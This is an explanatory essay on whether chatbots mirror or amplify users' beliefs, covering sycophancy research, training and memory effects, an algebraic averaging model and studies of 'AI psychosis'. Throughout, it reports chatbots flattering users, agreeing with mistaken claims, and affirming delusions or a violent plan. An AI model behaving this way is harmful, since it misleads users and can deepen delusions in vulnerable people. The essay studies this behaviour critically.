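# Do Chatbots Mirror or Amplify What Their Users Believe?

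## What it means to reflect or amplify a belief

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to look things up and to talk through opinions, such as whom to vote for or whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. The replies often resemble what the person already thought, and there are several possible explanations. A chatbot may reflect the opinion, giving back roughly what it received. It may amplify the opinion, so that the person leaves with a stronger version of it. Or it may push everyone towards much the same position, and seem to agree with some users only because they already held a similar view.

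### From conversation to reply

Every chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a large set of numbers that a company has adjusted to fit patterns in text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that the model predicts the next most likely word, adds it to the text, and then predicts again. The process involves some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

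The model bases its prediction on much more than the latest question. By default it keeps nothing between requests, so the developer's program resends the full conversation each time, as Anthropic's programming guide *Using the Messages API* explains. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on chatbots and mental health, lists two further inputs. These are a system prompt (standing instructions that the user may never see) and, in some products, an external store of information about the user. A person who opens with "I've always thought the congestion charge was a tax on the poor" therefore changes the input to every later reply in that conversation, including replies to neutral-sounding questions.

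### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than accuracy warrants. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, describe it as "excessive agreement or flattery". Agreement isn't excessive when the user has the facts right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only agreement with claims that called for correction, qualification or resistance.

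Researchers have not settled when a chatbot's agreement with a user becomes excessive. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Nearly all the experts (94.3%) thought sycophancy was a significant problem, but they differed considerably over which behaviours count as sycophantic. This disagreement affects how models are ranked. Google's Gemini is the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark based on factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on one based on personal advice. Sycophancy is even harder to identify in matters of opinion, because there is no correct answer to compare the reply with. Under one proposal described in the paper, a reply is sycophantic if it shifts further towards the user's stated position than a perfectly rational reasoner would shift on the same evidence.

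Sycophancy, however it is defined, describes a chatbot's replies, while amplification is a change in the user's view. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot may flatter a user without changing their opinion, and well-founded agreement may strengthen a user's opinion without being sycophantic.

The usual explanation for sycophancy is training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text (pre-training) and trains it further on examples of ideal responses (supervised fine-tuning). The model then writes responses that are scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Some of the scores come from people, such as raters who compare two responses or users who press a thumbs-up button. If people tend to favour responses that agree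 with them, the training will favour agreement too.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on human ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) makes agreement with a mistaken user more common. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by e^(βR), where R is its reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βR) is higher among replies that agree with the user than among replies that correct them. When β is small, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups.

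The size of the effect also depends on how often the model agreed with mistaken users before training. Suppose every agreeing reply scores one point higher than every correcting reply, and β is 1. A model that agreed half the time would then agree 73% of the time, but one that agreed 2% of the time would rise only to about 5%. Training therefore adds little agreement when the model was already confident of the right answer.

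In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT‑4o model made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and the company began withdrawing it within days. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Because OpenAI made the changes at the same time, the episode is only suggestive evidence that rewarding the clicks made ChatGPT more sycophantic.

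On average, raters only slightly prefer replies that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies in three public collections of human preferences. In the collection with the strongest preference for agreement, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with the rest tied. In the collection with the weakest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often largest where the user was right, but it was sometimes strong where the user was wrong. When users made invalid moral claims, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators sampled across five countries for another collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The preference seems to depend a great deal on who the raters are and what they think their job is.

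There is also direct evidence against the ratings being the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy after each training stage. On each of three tests, the models' sycophancy scores before preference training were at least 92% of their scores afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

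Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, suggest that the disagreement over origins is partly about measurement. A model changes its answer only when the influence of the user's claim outweighs the model's preference for its own answer, so a count of changed answers can't separate the two. Measuring them separately in 13 versions of open models, they found that after pre-training alone, every model deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. The tendency to drop an answer after a bare objection ("Are you sure?") was largely absent at that stage and appeared with later training. This second finding depends on the kind of objection. When Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations, models with only pre-training gave way more often than the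 finished ones. So ratings can push a model towards agreement, and probably did in April 2025, but much of the tendency is present before any rater sees a reply.

### What stored memory adds

Memory lets a chatbot use what a user said in earlier conversations. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, most of them saved at the user's request. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in April 2025 that compiles a summary from past chats without being asked, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole memory system around that process. The intended use is, for example, to give vegetarian recipes to someone who once mentioned being vegetarian. But the mechanism isn't limited to food, so a political opinion the user expressed in March could affect the reply to a neutrally worded question in June.

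Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people and compared models' replies with and without that material. Adding a memory profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more prone to giving overly agreeable personal advice and GPT 4.1 Mini 16% more prone, but made no significant difference to GPT 5.1. Political explanations moved towards the user's perspective only where the model could infer it, as one would expect if memory works by giving the model a view to reflect.

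A match with the user's persona cannot fully explain unwarranted agreement, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a conversation belonging to a different persona also increased it. But the largest increase in their tests, about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, came from placing a matching profile directly before the question.

### Direction, extremity and certainty

"My view got stronger" can mean several things, and studies measure different ones. On a scale from −5 (strongly against a congestion charge) through 0 (neutral) to +5 (strongly in favour), the direction of a view is which side of zero it falls on. Its extremity is its distance from zero, so +3 and −3 are equally extreme. Certainty is how sure the person is, and researchers have to ask about it separately, with a question such as "How confident are you in that answer, from 0 to 100?"

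A person who moves from +2 to +4 becomes more extreme without changing sides. A person can also stay at +2 while their confidence rises from 60 to 90. A survey that measured only position would miss the rise in confidence, although the person may now be much harder to persuade of anything else.

### Comparing like with like

Asking people what they believe before and after they talk to a chatbot is not enough to show that the chatbot caused a change. People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot may differ from those who don't, so researchers assign conversations at random. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, and a later difference between them can be attributed to the conversation.

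The most informative comparison is with a no-chat control, a randomly chosen group that either doesn't talk to a chatbot or talks to one about an unrelated subject. Views change even when nobody tries to change them. People who first give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, because part of the first answer was mood or accident. Suppose a group's average drops from +4 to +3.7 after talking to a chatbot, while a similar group with no chat drops from +4 to +3.5. The chatbot kept views 0.2 points more extreme than they would otherwise have been, even though they became milder. An experiment that compares an agreeable chatbot only with a disagreeable one has no such baseline, so it can't show which of the two moved people.

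Studies also use different scales, but readers can compare their results using the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much answers typically vary between people. An effect in SD units is the change divided by the SD. When Ye and colleagues asked their experts to rate the statement that sycophancy is a significant problem, on a scale from 1 to 7, the SD was 0.91. A shift of 0.3 points there would be 0.33 SD. On a question with an SD of 2, the same shift would be 0.15 SD. A given shift therefore looks larger in SD units when people agreed more to begin with.

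### A simple averaging model

The simple algebraic model below defines the difference between reflection, amplification and a common push exactly. It only illustrates the logic, and experiments are needed to test whether people really change their minds this way.

Let b0 be the user's view before the conversation, on the scale from −5 to +5. The chatbot expresses the position

m = c + r·b0

where c is its default position, the one it expresses to a neutral user, and r is its reflection rate, the amount by which its expressed position moves when the user's moves by one unit. The user then goes part of the way towards what the chatbot expressed:

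b1 = b0 + w(m − b0)

The user's weight, w, is the share of the distance that the user covers. At w = 0 the user ignores the chatbot and at w = 1 the user adopts its position outright. Putting the first equation into the second gives

b1 = (1 − w + w·r)·b0 + w·c

The last term, w·c, is the same for everybody. Subtract one user's final view from another's and it cancels, which leaves the gap between them multiplied by

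g = 1 − w + w·r

This is the amplification factor. It can also be written 1 + w(r − 1), so it is on the same side of 1 as r, provided users give the chatbot any weight.

When r = 1 and c = 0, the chatbot expresses exactly the user's own position, and the user's view does not change. When r is above 1, the chatbot expresses an exaggerated version of that position, and users with opposing views move further apart. When r is below 1, they move closer together, even if the chatbot leans noticeably towards each user's side, as it does at r = 0.5.

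Suppose a chatbot has c = −2 and r = 0.5, and its users have w = 0.2. A user at −2 hears −3 and ends at −2.2. A user at +2 hears −1 and ends at 1.4. Someone who studied only the first user would report amplification, or moderation if they studied only the second. The gap between the two users has shrunk from 4 to 3.6, so g is 0.9.

Compare a chatbot that has no lean but does exaggerate, with c = 0 and r = 1.5, talking to the same two people:

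| | Leaning chatbot (c = −2, r = 0.5) | Exaggerating chatbot (c = 0, r = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Position expressed to the user at −2 | −3 | −3 |
| That user's final view | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Position expressed to the user at +2 | −1 | +3 |
| That user's final view | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Gap afterwards (4 before) | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Amplification factor g | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The user at −2 hears the same position from both chatbots and ends in the same place. Distinguishing amplification from a push common to all users therefore requires data from beyond that side, and data from users on the other side is enough. Neutral users help too, because the leaning chatbot would move them to −0.4, while the exaggerating one would leave them at zero.

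Real gaps between users' beliefs can also narrow or widen for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. Convergence therefore means that users who start on opposite sides end up closer together than they would have without the chatbot, and divergence means that they end up further apart. Measuring either one again requires a control group that doesn't use the chatbot.

If the two users keep returning to the leaning chatbot and nothing else changes, both drift towards −4, the one point at which the chatbot expresses exactly what the user already thinks. After ten conversations, the first user is at about −3.3 and the second, who began in favour, is at about −1.9. Their views have moved closer together, even though the first user has become more extreme. One side becoming more extreme therefore doesn't prove that a population is splitting. With the exaggerating chatbot, ten conversations would move both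 users past the ends of the scale, a sign that a straight-line model can't stay accurate for long at the extremes.

The algebra has no term for certainty. A user at −2 who hears −2 stays at −2, however the conversation affects their confidence. A chatbot with r = 1 therefore looks harmless here even if everyone who talks to it becomes more stubborn. Bayesian models can represent that change because they track both what a person believes and how sure they are.

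The weight w is also fixed, though a sensible user would adjust it. Agreement from a chatbot that agrees with everyone carries no information, so a user who knew this would give it little weight but take the chatbot's rare disagreement seriously. How much this protects people depends on whether they notice the agreeableness, and Dohnány and colleagues report that users typically underestimate it.

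## Competing accounts of what chatbots do to users' thinking

The averaging model does not specify the values of r, c and w for real chatbots and users, and much of the dispute about chatbots reflects different guesses about these values. Four competing accounts describe the chatbot as a mirror, an amplifier, a co-author or an independent source of information. The argument is largely about delusions, false beliefs that a person keeps despite clear evidence against them, because those are the cases newspapers reported. But several of the writers expect milder versions of the same processes in ordinary opinions.

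### The mirror

In 2022, people disagreed sharply about whether language models understood anything, and three interviews with models had led to very different conclusions. In *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (2022), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski suggested that a model's apparent intelligence may reflect the interviewer's own. In the ordinary Turing test, a person questions a machine to see whether it can pass for human. Sejnowski called his idea a reverse Turing test because the replies might reveal more about the questioner than about the machine.

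The Salk Institute's *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023) gives the example of asking GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for the world record for walking across the English Channel. GPT-3 answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. According to the article, it would have called the question nonsense if the user had first told it to give that reply to nonsensical questions. So the model could detect the absurdity, but whether it did depended on how the user worded the conversation.

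A chatbot could match a user's intelligence without matching their opinions, for example by discussing the congestion charge at the user's level while disagreeing about it. The Salk Institute article links the two by adding that chatbots take on the interviewer's opinions as part of the character they adopt. It says this strengthens the interviewer's biases, which goes beyond reflecting them.

The psychiatrist and neuroscientist Michael Halassa uses a similar idea to criticise press coverage of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, in chatbot users. Headlines had described chatbots as manipulating and preying on people. In *AI Psychosis?*, he objects that language models lack most of what manipulation would require, and that people readily infer a mind behind anything that responds coherently. He thinks it more likely that users encounter their own thoughts in a more articulate form,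 much as someone who writes in a journal for hours can build an elaborate theory of their circumstances. He also suspects that some people blame a manipulative machine because that is easier than accepting their own vulnerability. If so, patients' accounts are weak evidence of whether the chatbot led them or they led it.

The writer Cory Doctorow gives a darker account in *AI psychosis and the warped mirror* (2025), a post on his blog Pluralistic. He argues that a language model has no intent to communicate anything, so people who prompt one for weeks fill it with their own intentions and are frightened when they see these reflected in the output. Doctorow compares chatbots with online forums for people who believe that an organised group is stalking them. Forum members may have some doubt about their delusion when another member's slightly different one seems foolish, or when that member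 calls them paranoid. A chatbot's version of the delusion comes from the user, so it doesn't provide this small source of doubt.

In the averaging model, a mirror has r close to 1 and c close to 0, so what users hear depends mostly on their own views and very little on which chatbot they use. The user's view doesn't change, whatever their weight. Unless the user mistakes the echo for a second opinion, their certainty shouldn't change either, because an echo contains no new evidence. Halassa thinks people whose grip on reality is already fragile may make that mistake.

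Differences between chatbots are hard to reconcile with this account. Hua, in *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), tested models on simulated users with psychotic symptoms. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised "a Copernican-level shift in perspective", while Kimi K2 told a user to get "immediate clinical help". Two quotations are little evidence of how often models respond in either way, but a chatbot that only mirrored its users could hardly have given the second response. Lopez, in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), describes people who act on behalf of chatbot characters, and attributes part of their motivation to an inflated self-importance that the AI "seeded and reinforced". Halassa himself notes that some documented cases involve people with no apparent psychiatric history, which is hard to explain if chatbots only mirror their users.

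*AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility* (2026), a letter to a clinical neuroscience journal, objects to emphasising how well users understand chatbots when the flattery comes from products that companies have optimised for engagement. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it would hold even if chatbots reflected their users perfectly, so it isn't evidence against describing them as mirrors. Evidence against that description would be several chatbots taking different positions in reply to the same message, or neutral users coming away with a leaning they didn't have before.

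### The amplifier

Dohnány and colleagues call their account bidirectional belief amplification, because the user's belief and the chatbot's replies each strengthen the other. The process is a loop:

1. The user voices a suspicion, for example that colleagues are leaving them out.
2. The chatbot has a tendency to agree, and its input now contains the suspicion, so it replies in a way that supports it.
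3. The user reads the fluent, confident reply as the judgement of a knowledgeable outsider. Confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits what one already believes, makes the reply easy to accept.
4. The suspicion grows, and the user states it more firmly in the next message.
5. The chatbot's input now contains the firmer statement along with its own earlier support, so the next reply goes further.

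The loop also affects what the user believes about the chatbot. Someone who comes to see it as an understanding companion may trust it more and spend less time with other people, who might disagree with them. Dohnány and colleagues call the outcome a "single-person echo chamber" and compare the extreme case to *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. They expect the danger to be greatest for people with existing mental health problems. People with psychosis, for instance, tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, which would mean a large w in the averaging model.

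A loop produces amplification, however, only if the chatbot repeatedly goes further than the user did. With w = 0.2 and c = 0, a user who starts at +2 and updates after each of ten replies ends at about 2.96 if r is 1.2, because each reply multiplies the user's position by 1.04. If r is 0.8, the multiplier is 0.96 and the user drops to about 1.33, even though the user and the chatbot still influence each other at every step. Evidence of influence in both directions is therefore not enough to show that beliefs are growing stronger.

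Alternatively, users can amplify their own beliefs by responding selectively to a chatbot's replies. Suppose a chatbot mirrors the user's view on average, but half its replies are one point more extreme than that view and half are one point milder. A user with confirmation bias might move 30% of the way toward the more extreme replies but only 10% of the way toward the milder ones. The user would then move away from neutral by an average of 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 points per reply, or one point after ten replies. A researcher who measured only the chatbot's replies would miss this amplification, because all of it comes from the user.

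Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, focus on the chatbot's side of the loop. They propose that three chatbot tendencies combine to produce an "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have lived through one. The first is linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot imitates the user's wording and sentence structure. The second is what they call hyperpersonalized generation, in which it produces new material that builds on the user's ideas and history. The third is sycophancy, in which it approves of what the user says without checking it against reality.

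These three tendencies would probably affect users differently. A chatbot can copy someone's sentence structure while disagreeing with them, so alignment need not change r. If alignment builds trust, as Augustin and colleagues think likely, it would raise w. Personalised material gives users fresh details and apparent reasons, which could make them more certain even if their position doesn't change. Only sycophancy acts directly on r, and the paper suggests that it may be the most consequential.

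There is some evidence for each tendency, but nobody has shown that they combine in this way. For alignment, Augustin and colleagues cite a test in which 16 models completed existing dialogues and adapted to their partners' style, including the length of their writing. They also cite an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, in which the model adapted mostly in response to the first message, while users' writing gradually became more like the model's. If alignment contributes to a spiral, the user may therefore change more slowly than the model.

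The amplifier account has a serious problem with causation. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. The chatbot may have triggered or amplified the illness, or the person may already have been ill and the chatbot merely became the subject of the delusion. Scott Alexander raises the same doubt in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, asking whether chatbots drive people crazy or merely attract the attention of people who already were. The cases that reach clinics and newspapers are also the severe ones, and nobody knows how many equally heavy users stay well. Dohnány and colleagues demonstrated the loop only in simulated conversations, with a language model playing the user, and they call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

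Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot would address the concern that those who seek chatbots out differ from those who don't. The amplification account would be doubtful if users with opposing views ended up no further apart and no more certain than a control group that didn't chat, especially after long conversations, which give the feedback loop the most time to work.

### The co-author

The mirror and amplifier accounts both assume that the user already holds the belief. In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, argues that a belief can also form in the interaction between the user and the chatbot. She draws on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend across a person and the tools or people they rely on. The best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps the address of a museum in a notebook. The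 philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does the job that memory does for other people. For Osler, the more someone uses a tool, trusts it and adapts it to themselves, the more their thinking is spread across it, and a chatbot with a memory can rank high on all three.

Thinking with a chatbot can go wrong because the chatbot makes errors. Osler imagines Otto replacing his notebook with a chatbot, which lists a nonexistent "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" among his favourite places. Otto then searches Manhattan for a museum he believes he remembers. But Osler is more interested in cases where the error starts with the user and the chatbot affirms and elaborates it. Her main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who discussed a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a chatbot companion before police arrested him at Windsor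 Castle in 2021.

Osler argues that chatbots are unusual because people use them as tools while also experiencing them as something like another person. People rely on each other to check what is real. Someone who hears a ringing noise, for example, may ask their partner whether they hear it too. Chatbots seem to offer the same check, but they often take the user's account as their starting point. Osler describes asking Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude treats the story as true and suggests talking to her mother, researching Swiss law or hiring a lawyer, whereas a family friend would probably ask some questions first.

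Osler doubts that better fact-checking will solve this, because a chatbot has little access to the facts of a user's private life. She also expects companies to protect the conversations that build emotional attachment. For example, Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* reports that after users complained about the less sycophantic ChatGPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI representatives said they would make it "warmer and friendlier".

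In one of Osler's examples, which involves no computer, a couple who share a false memory go over it together and become surer of it, though the memory itself stays the same. In the averaging model, r is 1, meaning no change. Osler also speculates that company makes people more likely to act on their beliefs. Psychiatrists have long noticed that people with delusions often don't act on them. For example, a patient who believes he is a general may not try to command an army. Chail did act, and Osler wonders whether the chatbot's part in his story made the difference. A survey that measured only how strongly people agreed with a statement would miss that effect too.

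Another argument for co-authorship starts from how models produce text. In pre-training, a model learns to continue writing by all sorts of people, and to do this well it must infer what sort of person is writing. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces this idea as the persona selection model. On this view, the helpful assistant is one of many characters the model could play, and the conversation so far affects which one writes the next reply.

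Suppose a user writes "those of us who've seen through the official story", as if the chatbot shared that view. Text like that occurs mostly between people who share the outlook, so the most likely reply is from a character who shares it too. That character will also hold related opinions, including some the user has never mentioned. The chatbot can therefore agree with the user even if it has no tendency to flatter. Later training and the system prompt hold the model to its role as an assistant, so a passing remark usually has little effect. But Augustin and colleagues accept that a user can gradually coax a chatbot into a very different role, sometimes without meaning to.

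If the persona argument is right, measuring opinion on a single scale misses much of a chatbot's influence. Someone who attacks the congestion charge in the language of a particular movement might get replies that also favour that movement's view of vaccines. The chatbot could match the user's position on the charge exactly and still introduce new beliefs about vaccines.

*Speaking to no one* (2026) casts doubt on whether a chatbot can help author a user's beliefs. A chatbot's language implies memory, understanding and presence, but there is no subject to have them. The paper calls this conflict ontological dissonance. It argues that vulnerable or isolated users may resolve it with a story of their own, in which the chatbot is a real partner whom someone has constrained or suppressed. On this reading, most of the story comes from the user. Augustin and colleagues also treat *folie à deux*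 as only a metaphor, since a chatbot has no delusion to pass on, but they think users and chatbots construct delusions jointly.

Osler reasonably answers that her argument attributes no human psychology to the chatbot, and that much of it matters even to readers who reject distributed cognition. The more useful question is who introduced each idea, which chat logs record. If nearly every element of a user's final belief appeared in the user's messages before it appeared in a reply, co-authorship would explain little that the amplifier account doesn't already explain.

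### The independent source

A chatbot may also add information and a position of its own. The same trained model serves many people, and even Osler grants that it draws on a shared body of information. If r is well below 1, people on opposite sides get overlapping facts and arguments and end up closer together.

This account has fewer explicit supporters than the others, at least in the literature on delusions, but Dohnány and colleagues allow for it. They suggest that as chatbots become ubiquitous, their influence on the wider population may come to depend more on perceived impartiality and access to knowledge than on companionship. They cite a study of general-knowledge questions in which how intelligent users thought chatbots were predicted changes in belief better than how conscious they thought them. If that holds elsewhere, changes in belief depend on how well informed the chatbot seems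 and don't require emotional attachment to it.

Osler borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Clowes in which Otto now keeps his favourite places in an app. The provider changes the free version, which starts giving him the ten most popular places in New York instead of his own list, and he doesn't notice. Everyone using the free version now gets the same answer. In the terms used here, r has fallen to zero and c determines where they all go. This doesn't require a machine that intends to manipulate anyone, so Halassa's objection to that idea doesn't apply.

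An independent source may moderate opinion or push it to one side, depending on its default position. But with repeated use, the default isn't where users finish. Like the users of the leaning chatbot in the averaging model, they drift towards a view that it repeats back unchanged. When r is below 1 (and w is above zero), that view is

b* = c/(1 − r)

With c = −1, users' views move toward −2 when r = 0.5 and toward −4 when r = 0.75. Users take longer to get there with the more agreeable chatbot. At w = 0.2, they cover half the distance in about 14 conversations, compared with about 7 with the less agreeable one. A chatbot with a slight lean can therefore move people further if it also has a strong tendency to agree with them, because after each small shift it agrees with their new view.

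The account looks weakest on private matters. A model may have learned a lot about road pricing, but its only information about a user's quarrel with their sister is what the user has written. The chatbot may also have no stable default. If two neutral wordings of a question draw opposite answers, c reflects the wording more than the chatbot. Finally, users have some control over what they hear. As Dohnány and colleagues point out, someone who dislikes a chatbot's persona can give it new instructions or start a fresh conversation.

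An r of 1 or more for a chatbot would contradict the prediction that opposed users converge. The claim that the chatbot steers people would fail if neutral users moved no more than a no-chat control group. That result alone wouldn't refute the whole account, because a balanced chatbot could moderate opinion without moving neutral users.

### Which accounts can hold together

The table restates the accounts in terms of the averaging model. Some entries are inferences, because none of the accounts use these symbols.

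| Account | Reflection rate r | Default position c | User's weight w | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Close to 1 | Close to 0 | Makes no difference | Steady, unless the user takes the echo for a second opinion |
| Amplifier | Above 1, or about 1 with a selective user | Close to 0 | Above 0, and larger for supportive replies | Rises |
| Co-author | About 1 on the user's own claim, with new claims added | Varies with the character and the shared story | Grows with trust and use | Rises as the story becomes more detailed |
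| Independent source | Below 1 | Much the same for everyone, not necessarily 0 | Depends on how knowledgeable and impartial the chatbot seems | Rises where the chatbot supports the user, may fall where it doesn't |

A chatbot can't be both an amplifier (r above 1) and an independent source (r below 1) for the same users, on the same subject, at the same stage of a conversation. But it can mirror a user's position and amplify the user's certainty about it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) sets out to model a problem that also centers on certainty, in which users become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs.

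Different accounts may also fit different people. For example, if conversations shrank the gap between opposed users to 0.95 times its original size for 99% of pairs but widened it to 1.5 times for the other 1%, the average amplification factor would be about 0.96. An experiment on ordinary users would correctly find convergence, but would probably provide no useful information about the few who moved far apart. Evidence that chatbots moderate most people's views therefore doesn't rule out a dangerous spiral in a small minority, and reports of spirals don't show that chatbots polarise the public.

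Even within that minority there may be more than one process. Augustin and colleagues adopt a typology that distinguishes chatbots as amplifiers, which worsen existing symptoms, from chatbots as catalysts, which bring on new symptoms in previously healthy people. They think the second group may have more in common with people drawn into conspiracy theories or cults than with people who have schizophrenia. The researcher Stevie Chancellor said in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that AI-driven delusions could be both new and an old tendency in a new form, since AI can spark a downward spiral but doesn't create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. Pluralistic (2026) treats a wider group as vulnerable. Nearly everyone has brief, baseless convictions, such as being certain of where they put something down, and Doctorow suggests that a habit of asking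 chatbots to explain things could turn one of these into a consistent but entirely wrong belief. That is closer to amplification than to his earlier image of the mirror.

The subject matters as well. On a public question with a large literature, such as the effect of a congestion charge on traffic, the model's training data includes information the user may not know, and r could be low. If the user asks whether their manager is plotting against them, the model has little to draw on except the user's own account. The same chatbot could therefore be an independent source for a person on one subject and close to a mirror on another.

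The value of r may also change with the length of the conversation. By the hundredth reply, the chatbot's input may include a long record of the user's claims and its own earlier support for them, so r might start below 1 and end above it. That would reconcile moderation in short experiments with amplification in long conversations, but it remains a conjecture until someone measures r at several points in the same conversation. If r stays level as conversations grow longer, the amplifier account's best explanation for a null result in short ones is wrong.

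Some cases fit none of the accounts well, because the harm doesn't lie mainly in a belief. *Playing with the dials of belief* (2026) describes people who become absorbed in working with a chatbot on a project that feels enormously important, and who neglect food, sleep and other people. The state resembles mania but may involve no clearly delusional idea, and these people's answers on an opinion scale might hardly change.

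## How closely chatbots' answers follow the user

Researchers can estimate r and c by asking a chatbot the same question while posing as users with different views. r is above zero if the answers lean towards each user's side, and below 1 if they differ by less than the users' views do. Several groups have measured this, mostly with language models playing the users, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Some find that chatbots tell each side what it wants to hear, while others find that chatbots draw both sides towards the centre.

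### A chatbot told to disagree

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues recruited 266 American adults, each of whom gave an opinion on one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. A randomly chosen third read a fixed statement against their own view and could search the web. Another third spent at least ten minutes debating the topic with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to take the opposite side. The rest had the same debate with a personalised version, whose instructions included each participant's demographic details, some of their general opinions and their written argument on the topic. Afterwards the participants rated the topic again, and the researchers asked the model for its rating in light of the conversation.

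On a five-point scale, the standard chatbot's position moved by 1.20 points and the personalised chatbot's by 1.46. People who debated the standard chatbot changed by only 0.12 points more than people who read the statement, and those who debated the personalised one by 0.18 more. Neither difference was statistically significant. The average gap between person and chatbot fell from about 3.5 points to about 1.7. The gap closed mainly because the chatbot moved in 89 of the 166 debates, and mainly because the person moved in 36.

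These results don't show that people's views are fixed. Even the people in the comparison group, who only read an opposing statement, changed by 0.75 points on average, and the 0.12 points are what debating added to reading. The statistical uncertainty is wide enough to allow an added change of almost half a point. The researchers also measured the size of each change without its direction, so someone who moved one point further from the opposing view counts the same as someone who moved one point toward it.

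Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplified the shifts in both the participants and the chatbot. But the participants' shifts differed by only 0.06 points between the two versions of the chatbot, far too little to distinguish from chance in groups of about 80. The chatbot's extra shift is more plausible, but judging from the averages and spreads in the paper, it also falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants rated the two versions about equally sycophantic.

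The chatbot's movement also has more than one explanation. Its instructions placed it opposite the user, which in the averaging model means an r of about −1. On average it ended near neutral without crossing to the user's side, so r rose towards zero. It may have been accommodating the user, or it may have been gradually dropping an assigned role and returning to a moderate default. Its response to emotional appeals favours accommodation. After such an appeal, the chatbot's next reply shifted its stance 40% of the time, although these appeals contain little new evidence.

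### Approval and imitation

A chatbot can approve of a user without adopting the user's outlook, or the reverse. For example, it might describe a news story from a liberal angle without expressing agreement with the liberal reader. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis*, another account of the two-week study of 38 people described earlier. They call replies that reflect the user's viewpoint "perspective mimesis."

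The researchers measured sycophancy using dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. A language model judged whether each chatbot reply found any fault with the person asking. (In earlier work led by Cheng, which introduced this test, 42% of the time models approved of behaviour that the forum had condemned.) When they added two weeks of a participant's conversations to the input, Claude Sonnet 4's sycophancy rate rose from 59% to 71%. GPT-4.1 Mini's rate, which had little room to rise, went from 89% to 91%.

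To measure mimesis, the imitation of a user's perspective, the researchers asked the models to explain a possible US government policy on each of ten subjects, such as immigration or taxes. Participants then rated how closely the explanations matched their own perspective. Mimesis depended on whether the model could infer the user's views. The models inferred the politics of 58% of participants at least somewhat accurately, and the personality of 88%. Sycophancy, by contrast, increased regardless of what the participant had been talking about.

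On political questions, r should therefore be close to zero for a user who has revealed nothing. But a chatbot can approve of users without knowing their views. If two people who had quarrelled each described the quarrel to the same chatbot, it might tell each of them that they had done nothing wrong. On the question of who was right, r would then be close to 1.

### Different answers for different users

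In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots describe politics differently to liberals and conservatives. They had a DeepSeek model play five characters, from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The characters never stated their ideology outright. Each character talked to ChatGPT-4o about immigration, elections and vaccines in 100 runs per tone. The researchers then repeated the exercise with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

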